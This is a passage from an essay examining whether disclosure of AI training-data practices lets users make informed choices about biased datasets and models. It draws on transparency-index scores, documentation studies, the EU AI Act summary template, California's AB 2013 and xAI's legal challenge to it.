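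Two philosophers give the example of a man with advanced cancer who could live a few years longer with chemotherapy, but would probably lose his appetite and get mouth ulcers. He comes from a culture in which food is central, and sees little point in living if he can't enjoy it. An AI system recommends palliative care, partly because of his ethnicity, which correlates with preferences like his. Hearing how chemotherapy would affect his enjoyment of food would help him and his doctor, whereas learning that the system had used his ethnicity would not. They conclude that an algorithm that can give people such reasons doesn't need to be transparent as well.

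The example supports asking data teams for reasons as well as logs. But the patient needs one decision that is right for him, while a dataset has many users with different purposes. Even if the investor has excellent reasons for wanting 40% women, the researcher who wants photographs that match actual executives will still need to know what the team deleted.

People can also invent good reasons for a decision after making it. The same philosophers imagine a bank whose algorithm refuses a Black applicant for having a credit score below 720, but typically refuses similar white applicants only below about 660, and gives a reasonable justification each time. They reply that auditors could discover the unfairness by comparing the justifications across many applicants. Auditors of a dataset would need to compare what the team deleted with what it kept, which requires a record. A team that had copied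 another project's blocklist could write a sensible defence of removing obscene pages without revealing that the list included the word "sex".

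## Whether disclosure gives users an informed choice

A record that shows the word "sex" on a blocklist is useful only to someone who reads it and can do something about it. Advocates of disclosure want users to choose their data and models with such facts in mind. For that choice to be an informed one, four conditions have to hold:

- Someone has published the facts that matter for the decision.
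- The user reads them and understands what they mean for the task.
- A better dataset or model exists.
- The user is able to switch to it, or to change the data.

Suppose 100 companies are each choosing a dataset, and 60 of them can look up the relevant facts. (These figures are invented.) Of those 60, 30 read the documentation, 20 of the 30 understand it, 10 of the 20 find a better dataset, and 5 of the 10 are free to switch. If every data team published the facts and these proportions stayed the same, only about three more companies would make an informed choice.

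The people a model affects usually don't choose it. An employer picking a hiring program, for example, may care more about its price than about whether it underrates women.

### What developers publish

Publication is the easiest condition to check, and large developers often fail it. Stranisci and Hardmeier read 55 technical reports for their study of filters and found that developers had become less open about filtering. The makers of C4 released both filtered and unfiltered text, but more recent reports tend to follow a documentation template and describe the filters only in general terms. Google's report on its Gemma models mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content". Readers can't tell which classifiers Google used, how strict they were or how much text they removed. For ten other models, including GPT-4, DeepSeek-V3 and a 2023 version of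 Claude, Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of such filtering.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100, with one point for each kind of information they disclose. Twelve points cover how a company acquired its data. Five more cover the data's size, languages and subjects, whether any outsider has access to the data, and whether the company gives enough detail for someone else to rebuild them.

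| Company | Acquiring data | Properties of data |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% |
| *Average of all 13* | 31% | 15% |

Eight of the 13 companies scored nothing for the properties of their data. Without IBM, the average would be 8%.

The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. The fall may be partly due to a harder test, since 55 of the 100 points were for new kinds of information. But companies also cooperated less. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, 30% of the companies that the researchers contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before. Wan and colleagues think that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from discussing their training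 data. IBM's score shows that a company can still disclose far more than most do.

A user wouldn't learn much about bias even if a company earned full marks on the index. No point requires a company to report how often its data mention women, or whose writing its filters removed.

Many smaller datasets have no documentation, or documentation with little about bias. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. Only 30.9% had a dataset card, the platform's standard documentation page, with any text on it, but those datasets accounted for 95% of downloads. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, the section on social impact, biases and other limitations made up only 2.1% of the text. The platform has grown greatly since then, so these shares may have changed.

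Disclosure in research papers is also incomplete. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope et al., 2021) describes an earlier study of papers that trained models on Twitter data. Of the papers that had people label new data, about 75% gave some information about the labellers, but only 11% released the labelled data for others to check.

### Whether anyone reads it

Some evidence suggests that documentation helps people who use it. Karen Boyd (2021), in *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*, asked 23 machine learning engineers to think aloud as they solved a problem with an intentionally troubling dataset. Eleven also received a datasheet. They referred to it, and they raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the 12 without one.

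The sample is small, and engineers may read more carefully when a researcher is listening than they would under a deadline. The result also concerns only whether engineers notice a problem, and an engineer who notices that a dataset contains few women may still use it because the alternative costs more.

*Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (Heger et al., 2022) reports interviews with 14 practitioners at one large technology company, who also answered datasheet questions about their own datasets. The practitioners often struggled to work out what someone unfamiliar with the data would need to know, and they didn't connect the questions with the harm their data might do. They wanted documentation that suited their kind of data, fitted into the software they already used and was filled in automatically where possible.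 The wish for automation conflicts with Gebru and colleagues' hope that answering the questions by hand would make teams reflect, and it suggests that many teams didn't reflect much when they did answer by hand.

Comparing datasets is harder still, because each team records different things. In *Right the Docs*, Reid and Williams (2023) interviewed 13 people who work with voice recordings or similar data, and examined the documentation of nine voice datasets. Speech recognition requires recordings of many different speakers, while speech generation requires many recordings of the same person, so developers have to know who is speaking and for how long. The documentation often didn't meet their needs, and they couldn't easily compare datasets. One developer who needed a balance of men's and women's voices said they sometimes couldn't find such details.

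AI agents could do some of this reading. Wan and colleagues had their own team and an agent built on Claude 4 search for published information about six companies that didn't submit reports to the transparency index. On average, the agent found material the team had missed for 13 of the 100 points, and the team found material the agent had missed for 8. The agent did worse than the team on training data and computing, perhaps because the facts are in a few long documents that need close reading. Experts also had to check whether the agent's findings were relevant.

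Newer models are probably better at comparing datasheets. A small company could have one compare 50 overnight and avoid much of the reading, but the comparison would still lack any facts that nobody has published.

### Datasets that outlast their warnings

People keep using datasets with serious problems, whether or not they have heard about the problems. Kenneth Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cited three collections of pictures of people. Two of the collections, Duke University's campus footage and Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, went offline in 2019, but researchers kept using them, partly through modified versions that other teams had made and still offered for download.

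The third collection, Labeled Faces in the Wild, stayed online. Its makers warn on its website that good results on it don't show that a program is suitable for commercial use, but they couldn't have warned about every later use. Another team added simulated masks to the faces to help programs recognise people who cover theirs. Such programs could be convenient during a pandemic, but they could also help the police identify protesters.

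A notice on the original website doesn't reach someone who downloads a modified copy elsewhere. A Croissant record could lead that person back to the warning if whoever made the copy named the original dataset in the record. Researchers who do see a warning still have a reason to ignore it, because they need to use the same pictures as earlier studies to compare results.

These cases are as much a problem for removal as for disclosure. Taking down the official copy didn't delete other copies, and models already trained on the pictures still worked. A team has much more control over a dataset before releasing it than after.

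### Renting a finished model

How much a user can do with a disclosed fact depends on the user's position. Suppose an employer wants to use a language model to screen job applicants and learns that women are rare in the model's training data.

| Position | Possible responses |
|---|---|
| The employer trains its own model | Choose other data, add records of women or change the filters before training |
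| The employer adapts a free model | Pick another model or fine-tune this one, though the earlier bias may survive |
| The employer rents a model online | Change the instructions, test the answers or rent from another company |
| A person applies for the job | Apply elsewhere, complain or sue |

Few employers train their own language models. In its report for the index, IBM said that one of its smaller language models cost about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. An employer that rents a model can't change what it learned in pretraining, however good the documentation is.

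The employer can look for another supplier, but its choice is narrow. If it insisted on knowing which licensed collections a model was trained on, it would have to choose IBM, the only one of the 13 companies that named them, even if IBM's model were worse at assessing applicants. Switching might also make little difference, because rival models were trained on many of the same web pages.

A test would be more useful to this employer than a list of sources. The employer could send the model pairs of CVs that are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's, and compare the scores. Facts about the training data would still help it decide what to test. If the text was almost all English, for instance, the employer should also try CVs in Portuguese. But a developer that published the results of such tests would probably help renters more than one that published only the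 size of its dataset.

### Europe's public summary

Governments have begun to require some disclosure of training data. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that ignore the duty.

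In the Commission's template, companies report the types of data they used, a range for the data's size, the names of large public datasets, and whether they used their customers' data or synthetic data generated by a model. They also list the websites that supplied the most text, up to the top 10%, though small companies list fewer. The final part covers copyright and the removal of illegal content.

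Companies have started to comply. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) are dated in the last three days of July 2026, just before the Commission could impose fines. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) followed in September. That summary also covers later releases of the model, so customers can't use it to find out what changed between releases.

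The list of websites is probably the most useful part of the template for judging bias. Outsiders could match it with ratings of news outlets, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did for the contents of FineWeb, or count how many of the sites are African. The size ranges are much less informative. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), so one dataset in that range could be 10,000 times as large as another.

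The list also doesn't show what happened to the text after collection. If two companies copied the same sites and one then applied C4's blocklist, which removed text in African American English at the highest rate, their lists would still be identical. This omission is less surprising because the summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest enforce their rights.

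### California's twelve topics

California's AB 2013 is more directly about informed choice. Its sponsor said it would let consumers compare AI systems and decide whether to trust them, according to Perkins Coie's *AB 2013*. The bill created *Civil Code section 3111*, which has required developers of generative AI to post documentation of their training data since January 2026. The requirement covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones.

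*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the twelve topics that developers must cover. They include who supplied or owns the datasets, how many items they contain, whether they include personal information or copyrighted works, when the company collected them and whether it used synthetic data. None covers which people the data represent. The closest topic is whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data. The company with the football forum could answer that it deleted toxic posts to make its chatbot polite, without disclosing that it deleted women's posts at a higher rate than men's.

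The early statements are very general. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists public data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and puts the amount at "trillions of tokens". Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) lists public, licensed and proprietary datasets, and describes their purpose as furthering the company's mission to unite "emotional intelligence (EQ) and raw intelligence (IQ)".

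An employer comparing the two companies' models would learn that both were trained on public text, text from other companies and synthetic text, but not whether either model associates nurses with women. An artist who wanted to know whether a model was trained on a particular drawing might get the name of a source and a range of dates, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

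PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad, with little detail about particular datasets. Other developers may imitate these disclosures. The law firm Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) reports that many developers seem to have been waiting for large companies to show them how to comply.

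### xAI's challenge

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the California law in December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company argues that California is forcing it to speak, taking its property without payment and enforcing a rule too vague to follow. It also claims that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect.

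In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal of that refusal on 18 November but hadn't published a decision by 28 November. The duty to publish therefore remained in force, and no court had made a final ruling on whether the law is constitutional.

California's defence of its data disclosure law shows how informing consumers can conflict with protecting trade secrets. MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general told the appeals court the information would "help consumers decide" which model to use. But the state's lawyers also argue that the law calls only for high-level descriptions, and that xAI hasn't identified a trade secret it would have to reveal. A more general description is easier to defend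 against xAI's objection but less helpful to consumers. Requiring exact filters and figures for each group would be more useful to them, but would also strengthen xAI's argument about trade secrets.

However, a company could disclose some facts about bias while revealing very little else. It could report how its filters treated different dialects, or how often nurses are called "she" in its training text, without naming any sources.

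### The general case against disclosure

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that laws requiring companies and professionals to inform people about things like loans, medical treatment and privacy usually fail because they depend on too many people doing difficult things well. Lawmakers have to work out which facts matter, companies have to explain them, and readers have to find, understand and use them. Lawmakers keep passing these laws because they cost the government little and hardly anyone objects to giving people information.

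Ben-Shahar and Schneider also point out that each new document competes with all the others for readers' attention. A company using a model built from 20 datasets, each with a datasheet of 50 answers, would have 1,000 answers to read. At a minute each, that would take almost 17 hours. A shorter document would be easier to read but would leave out facts that some users need. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that most people want advice about what to do and have little interest in the data behind it.

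Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford (2018), in *Seeing Without Knowing*, raise a different objection, that seeing inside a system doesn't by itself give anyone control over it. If people learn that a company has done something wrong and nothing happens to the company, disclosure has achieved little and may leave them more cynical. A company can also hide an important fact in a mass of unimportant ones. Ananny and Crawford add that the ideal of transparency puts the burden on individuals to find the information, interpret it and protect themselves.

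A job applicant, for example, could read the developer's statement, understand it and find evidence of bias, but would still need the employer to change its program, or a court to make it do so.

These arguments are strongest against documents for the general public. A developer about to spend millions of dollars training a model has more reason to read a datasheet than a patient has to read a consent form, and is better able to use it. In the transparency index, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged about five times as many points as the rest for data, computing and other inputs. Business customers may be better than consumers at getting answers, although four companies are too small a sample to prove it.

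### Readers who aren't users

Defenders of disclosure can reply that ordinary users don't have to read the disclosures if auditors, journalists and regulators do. CAIDP, a campaign group that supports the California law, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that reporters and researchers rely on such information to assess risks. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) puts more weight on users' own decisions, as consumers and as citizens.

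Geiger and colleagues describe the case of two researchers who claimed that their program could distinguish criminals from other people by their faces. The researchers had taken the criminals' pictures from prison mugshots and the others from professional networking profiles. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West pointed out that people usually smile in profile pictures but not in mugshots, so the program was probably detecting smiles. They needed to know where the photographs came from to make this criticism. A police department might never have spotted the flaw itself, but any department could avoid the program once the two critics had explained it.

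Most of what researchers know about filters also depends on this kind of access. Dodge and colleagues could measure which dialects C4's blocklist removed because they could obtain the text, the list and an unfiltered version. They couldn't have done so from a statement that a company had removed "harmful or low-quality content". So the reply works only if outsiders get much more detail than the California statements provide. They might get it privately, for example if a company lets an auditor examine data it can't lawfully publish. Users would then have to trust the auditor, but most would have to trust someone even if the data were public.

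Intermediaries can also press companies to disclose more. In 2024, the makers of the transparency index asked companies to prepare reports, and the companies published new information for an average of 16.6 of the 100 points. But many companies declined to take part the following year, and one said its team was too busy to prepare a report.

An auditor's findings matter only if someone responds to them. Critics' findings about TinyImages and ImageNet, for example, made a difference because they led to the removal of data. CAIDP argues that if the best protection is to leave out data that could help people build weapons, the public needs some way to check that a company has done so. Auditors and regulators can also act for people who never had a choice, such as job applicants, whom better documentation for employers may not help.

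### Easier to begin

Disclosure has no advantage over removing bias when the two tasks are equally specific. For example, it is feasible both to count the women in 1,000 photographs and to delete 625 photographs of men to meet a stated norm.

Disclosure is easier to begin than removing bias, because a team can report that 150 of its photographs show women even while people disagree about how many should. The team can also correct a mistaken count later. These advantages matter particularly for a dataset with many uses.

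Helping users choose well through disclosure looks no more tractable than producing unbiased data. Boyd's experiment offers encouraging evidence that engineers notice problems, but it doesn't show that they then choose better data or that anyone affected is treated more fairly. Researchers have taken tests of removal further by examining how the resulting models behave, though the results are mixed. Removal also requires less of users because, when it works, it protects job applicants even if the employer has never opened a datasheet.

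Disclosure comes closest to giving an informed choice to developers who train their own models and can choose among several datasets, like the company that needed abusive posts and could pick the cricket forum. An employer that rents its model, and its job applicants, depend much more on an auditor who can examine the data and a regulator who can require a change.
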